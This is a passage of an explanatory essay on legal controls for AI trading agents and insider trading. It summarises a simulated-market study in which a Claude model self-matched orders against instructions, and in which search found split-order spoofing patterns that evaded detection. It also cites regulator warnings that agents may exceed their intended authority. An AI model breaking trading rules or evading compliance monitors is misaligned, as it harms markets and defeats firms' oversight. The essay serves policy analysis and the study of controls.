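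*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) compares instructions with hard limits on trading, though not for inside information. The study ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to buy a set quantity cheaply or act as market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time. Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct, and some had a gate that checked each order and rejected those that broke preset limits.

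The rules detected only one kind of violation, self-matches, in which a trader's new order fills its own earlier one. Without the reminder or the gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. The one-sentence reminder cut that to 2 of 30, and the gate cut it to zero. The gate also reduced the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Haiku rarely matched its own orders, and the reminder made it trade less without any detectable benefit. This difference between the models is a reason to test an instruction on the model that will receive it.

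Nandi and colleagues caution that zero violations can be misleading. The gate rejects exactly the orders that the detector looks for, so the detector could not have found any. Similarly, if a restricted list blocks every order for the target, the bank cannot tell from the absence of such trades whether the agent has read the merger plan or is using it elsewhere.

The researchers also used a search program to look for ways around their rules against spoofing. It found patterns of split orders that raised no alerts. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all 2,400 sessions of them, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker.

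*TradeGauntlet* supports the general point that blocking an action is more reliable than reminding an agent not to take it, but the study does not cover MNPI. Its agents received no confidential information and faced no information barrier, and the simulated market had only one security, so they could not have traded a related company's securities. The study therefore does not show how often a current model would use a merger plan against instructions.

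### Where regulators stand

The SEC's proposal on predictive technology dealt with conflicts of interest, not inside information, though according to Manabat it would have covered tools as ordinary as Microsoft Excel. Its withdrawal in June 2025 left sections 15(g) and 204A unchanged. Both sections direct the SEC to require specific policies when it considers them necessary, so it could make rules on information barriers for AI agents without new authority from Congress.

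Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA Rule 3110 requires them to supervise their business, including their use of AI. In a 2020 report on AI, FINRA recommended that firms update how they manage model risks, but the report created no new obligations. FINRA explained in Notice 24-09, from June 2024, that existing rules apply to generative AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned that AI agents may exceed the authority their users intended and may unintentionally store or disclose sensitive data.

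SEC Rule 15c3-5 already requires something like a restricted list. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders from anyone restricted from trading the security.

### Does a firm need a policy for AI?

Manabat argues that existing law leaves too many gaps and that financial firms should write insider trading policies specifically for AI. Shame and fear of prison discourage people from breaking the law, but they do not restrain software. AI systems also change after their release, so a test on one date is poor evidence of later behavior. Employees also use tools that their firms have not approved. Manabat cites a survey in which 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools.

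Manabat's model policy would require regular audits, separate software licenses for different teams, and systems that do not train on what users enter. It would also give employees guidance on how to write prompts, because pressure in a prompt can make misconduct more likely. Most significantly, it would require human approval of every action an AI system selects.

Requiring a manager on the fund's side to approve the order for 20,000 target shares would offer less protection than it seems to. If the information barrier has kept the merger from him, he sees a plausible purchase at $35 and approves it. If he does know about the merger, he should not be approving the fund's trades. A compliance officer with access to the watch list, by contrast, could usefully check the order.

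The opposing view is that the present rules are enough because they adapt to each firm's business. Michael and colleagues suggest that the rules on policies may pose a more direct risk to firms than insider trading law does. *Marathon* and *Sound Point* support this view, since the SEC penalized both advisers for policies that overlooked a particular way of receiving secrets. A firm can also receive secrets through an AI agent that reads deal files.

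The two positions are closer than they appear. If section 204A already requires a policy that fits the firm's actual risks, a firm with trading agents needs the kind of policy Manabat recommends, whether or not the SEC ever writes a rule about AI. A specific rule would mainly tell firms in advance which controls are enough. Manabat acknowledges that the SEC's current priorities give firms little reason to hurry, but advises them to prepare for those priorities to change. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a different commission could seek one for what a bank does now.

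Writing a policy also carries a risk. In *Panuwat*, the employer's own policy helped establish the duty that the employee broke. If a bank's policy promises to keep its agents apart and the bank doesn't do so, the SEC could use that promise as strong evidence against it.

### Who falls outside these rules

Sections 15(g) and 204A do not cover retail investors. Robinhood is a registered broker, but section 15(g) concerns misuse by the broker and its associated persons, not by its customers. A banker's own AI assistant falls under his employer's policies because he is associated with the firm. If an employee of the bidder connects an assistant to both her work email and her brokerage account, nobody has a duty under these sections to keep the two apart.

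Developers are usually outside them too. Lawyers writing on LexBlog consider it unsettled whether an autonomous system that recommends or places trades gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. A developer that counted as an adviser could come under section 204A and need its own barriers between customers. Until a court or the SEC settles the question, the duty in variant B falls on the bank and, if it is an adviser, on the fund's manager. The developer, whose faulty memory system connected the two, is bound only by its contracts.

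Many firms that are not brokers or advisers also handle merger plans, including law firms, accountants, consultants and the merging companies themselves. These sections would not cover O'Hagan's law firm or Chiarella's printing company, and either could give an AI agent access to its clients' deals without any federal duty to write a policy about it.
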